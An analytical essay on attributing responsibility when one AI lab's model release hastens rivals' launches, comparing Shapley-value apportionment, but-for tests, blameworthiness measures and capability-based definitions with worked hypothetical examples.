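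The shares needn't be equal. In an example from Ferey and Dehez, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, and the fish die if the total exceeds 75 units. The first firm pours 50 and the others pour 30 each, so the fish die only if the first firm and at least one other pollute. The Shapley value gives the first firm two-thirds of the damage and the others a sixth each. If three releases put pressure on B in the same proportions, and B launched 30 days early as a result, their shares would be 20, five and five days. The but-for test would give the strongest release all 30 days and the others none.

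### What the Shapley value assumes

The Shapley value is the only method with four properties that Ferey and Dehez consider reasonable for the law. The shares add up to the whole. Causes that play the same part get the same share. A cause that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing, so a company that released a music generator in the same week as A would get zero. If a release had separate effects, dividing them one by one gives each cause the same total as dividing them together.

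Someone could prefer other properties. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves that the Shapley value is also the only method that satisfies another short list of conditions, but finds that it fails two others. The paper also discusses the Banzhaf index, which gives every combination of the other causes equal weight. The two methods give the same result when there are only two causes. If three labs released together and any one of them would have hastened B by 30 days, the Shapley value would give each lab ten days, while the Banzhaf index would give each 7.5 and leave 7.5 unassigned. The Shapley value is therefore more convenient for dividing a known number of days.

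This method needs more evidence than the but-for test because an outsider has to estimate when B would have launched with only A's release and with only C's, neither of which happened. Three releases have seven possible combinations and five have 31, so in practice the method is manageable for two or three causes.

The result also depends on how one counts the labs. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay that recommends the method for measuring charitable impact, shows that an organisation's share can change if one treats a government as ten agencies instead of one. If C releases two models on 1 March and an outsider counts them as separate causes, A's share of the 30 days falls from 15 to 10. Counting each company once, however many models it releases, prevents this.

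The imagined orders ignore who actually came first. The essay counts this as an advantage, because nobody can claim more of the impact by choosing to join earlier or later. But it can also assign credit to a release that had no influence. Suppose A releases on 1 March and B decides two days later to launch 30 days early. C releases on 10 March, which would have brought B's launch forward by 22 days if A had done nothing. The Shapley value would credit A with 19 days and C with 11, even though B made its decision before C's release. The calculation should include only triggers that B knew about when it decided.

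The same share can describe different situations. If neither release alone would have moved B, but both together moved it by 30 days, A and C would again get 15 days each. A could then have prevented the whole effect by waiting, whereas in the original example it could have prevented none of it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) similarly warns that its Shapley-based values show each player's responsibility relative to the others in one case, and aren't meant for comparing cases. An outsider should therefore publish the shares along with the estimated effect of each release alone and of both together.

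A lab deciding whether to release will care most about the but-for effect. If C will release anyway, A's restraint achieves nothing, and C can reason the same way about A. *Shapley values* gives the example of ten people who each copy the language model GPT-2 and publish it. One publication is enough to do the damage, so by the but-for test none of the ten did any harm. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) studies how such tests affect the incentives of people who cause an injury together. Giving A and C 15 days each at least prevents both from reporting that they had no effect.

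### A separate record of responsibility

A positive effect shows that A influenced B, but not whether either behaved badly. Free choice and foreseeability matter to that question but not to the dates, so the answer should be recorded separately. American tort law makes a similar separation. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes a two-step process that apportions damage first by causation and then by responsibility.

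Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, offer a way to organise the second record. They start by defining how much one person is to blame for a bad outcome. Blame depends on how much more likely the person believed their action made the outcome, compared with an alternative. It is reduced according to how much more burdensome the alternative would have been for them. The beliefs can be those the person ought to have had, so a drunk driver who thought it was safe to drive is still to blame.

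For example, suppose B believed there was a 12% chance of serious misuse if it launched on 22 March without red-teaming, and a 2% chance if it waited until 12 April. Suppose also that B's loss from waiting would have been 20 on a scale where 100 would be a complete excuse. B's blame is then the 0.10 difference in risk multiplied by 0.8, or 0.08. A's release can affect this figure by making waiting worse for B. If the loss would have been only 5 without A, B's blame would have been 0.095. A's pressure therefore reduces B's blame from 0.095 to 0.08, and the 21 days attributed to A don't reduce it further.

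A needs its own entry, stating what it expected B to do and what it would have lost by waiting. A might say that it expected C to release anyway. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the same excuse in an example with 100 fishermen, in which each overfishes because he rightly expects at least ten others to do so, and the fish die out. Judged alone, each fisherman bears almost no blame, although the group clearly caused the loss. The paper therefore assigns blame to the group first, based on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate, and then divides that blame among them with the Shapley value. If all the fishermen spoke different languages, the group would bear little blame because coordinating would have been hard. AI labs can talk to each other, though competition law limits what they may agree on.

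### Objections

Nobody can know the exact date on which B would otherwise have acted, but an outsider can often rule out large effects, especially on training, because labs need months to prepare a run. Effects on the launch date are harder to rule out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 came out, and Google released new models too. Taboga mentions speculation that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but says that no public evidence confirms it. If Anthropic did have such a reserve, K3 could have brought the launch forward by weeks without changing any training run. The public record is consistent with almost any effect on the launch date, including none.

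For many launches, the estimated effect will be a range that includes zero, so the definition is a poor basis for accusations until more labs let auditors see their calendars. Even so, it is better to leave the question undecided than to let B's chief executive decide it.

Even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. A strong release might slow a rival by dividing investors' money, as Anthropic's defenders argued about Claude 3. In Gan's model, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the commercial prize is large compared with what each lab is worth anyway, and speed up when the prize is smaller. Gan's main scenario falls on the boundary, where rivals don't react. The formula can represent a slowdown as a negative number, but a critic can't assume that a release speeds everybody up.

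The evidence rules also can't stop B from actually launching early just to make A look reckless. Suppose B truly planned to launch on 22 June and moves to 22 March for this reason. The effect is 92 days, and no audit will change that. The move would hurt B, but it might still be worthwhile if A had made its 30-day promise, because B's reputation for panicking could then block A's next release.

One answer is to judge A's promise against a forecast of B's reaction. Before A releases, an outside evaluator estimates that reaction from B's responses to earlier launches and seals the estimate. If the forecast was 10 to 30 days and B moved by 92, the effect is still recorded as 92 days, but A has kept its promise. The 62 days beyond the forecast count against B in the record of responsibility. B could still raise future forecasts by repeatedly overreacting, but it would have to launch a hurried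 product each time.

### Capability-based and mixed definitions

A capability-based definition is quicker to apply, and some people will prefer it because it is simpler. B also can't change A's score by talking or by hurrying. But somebody still has to choose the tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's archive to study how often labs release better models, begins with 24 benchmarks and drops four from its main analysis, three of them because people submit variants of models to them much more often than labs release flagship models. It also has to allow for tests on which the leading labs already score near the maximum. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at release, according to Taboga, but it led a leaderboard for frontend coding, so whether it advanced the frontier depends on the measure.

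The capability test also leaves out price. According to Taboga, DeepSeek R1 was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) for R1, compared with $60 for o1-preview, the early version of o1. Anyone who looked only at test scores would have seen little reason for rivals to react.

A mixed definition could require both a higher score and an effect on rivals. It would exclude a top-scoring model that changed nobody's plans, which seems right, but it would also exclude a free app that beat no rival on a test yet led all of them to launch early. A definition that required at least one of the two would include the app, but it would also include the harmless model.

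| | Capability-based | Effect-based, with the evidence rules | Mixed, requiring both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer arrives | Within days | Months later, often as a range | Months later |
| How a lab could distort it | A chooses favourable tests | B really hurries, at its own expense | Either way |
| What it misses | Cheap or popular models that alarm rivals | Influence that leaves no dated evidence | Everything that either of the others misses |

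A better way to combine the two measures is to use them at different times. On the day of release, analysts can use test scores, price and ease of access to forecast how rivals will react. Several months later, they can check the forecast against evidence about rivals' schedules.

The choice also depends on what the definition is for. A law that made labs wait before using a new frontier model would have to be applied before anyone could observe how the lab's rivals responded, so it would need to rely on tests, preferably ones the lab didn't choose. A lab's promise not to speed up the race is about its rivals' schedules, so test scores can't show whether the lab kept it.
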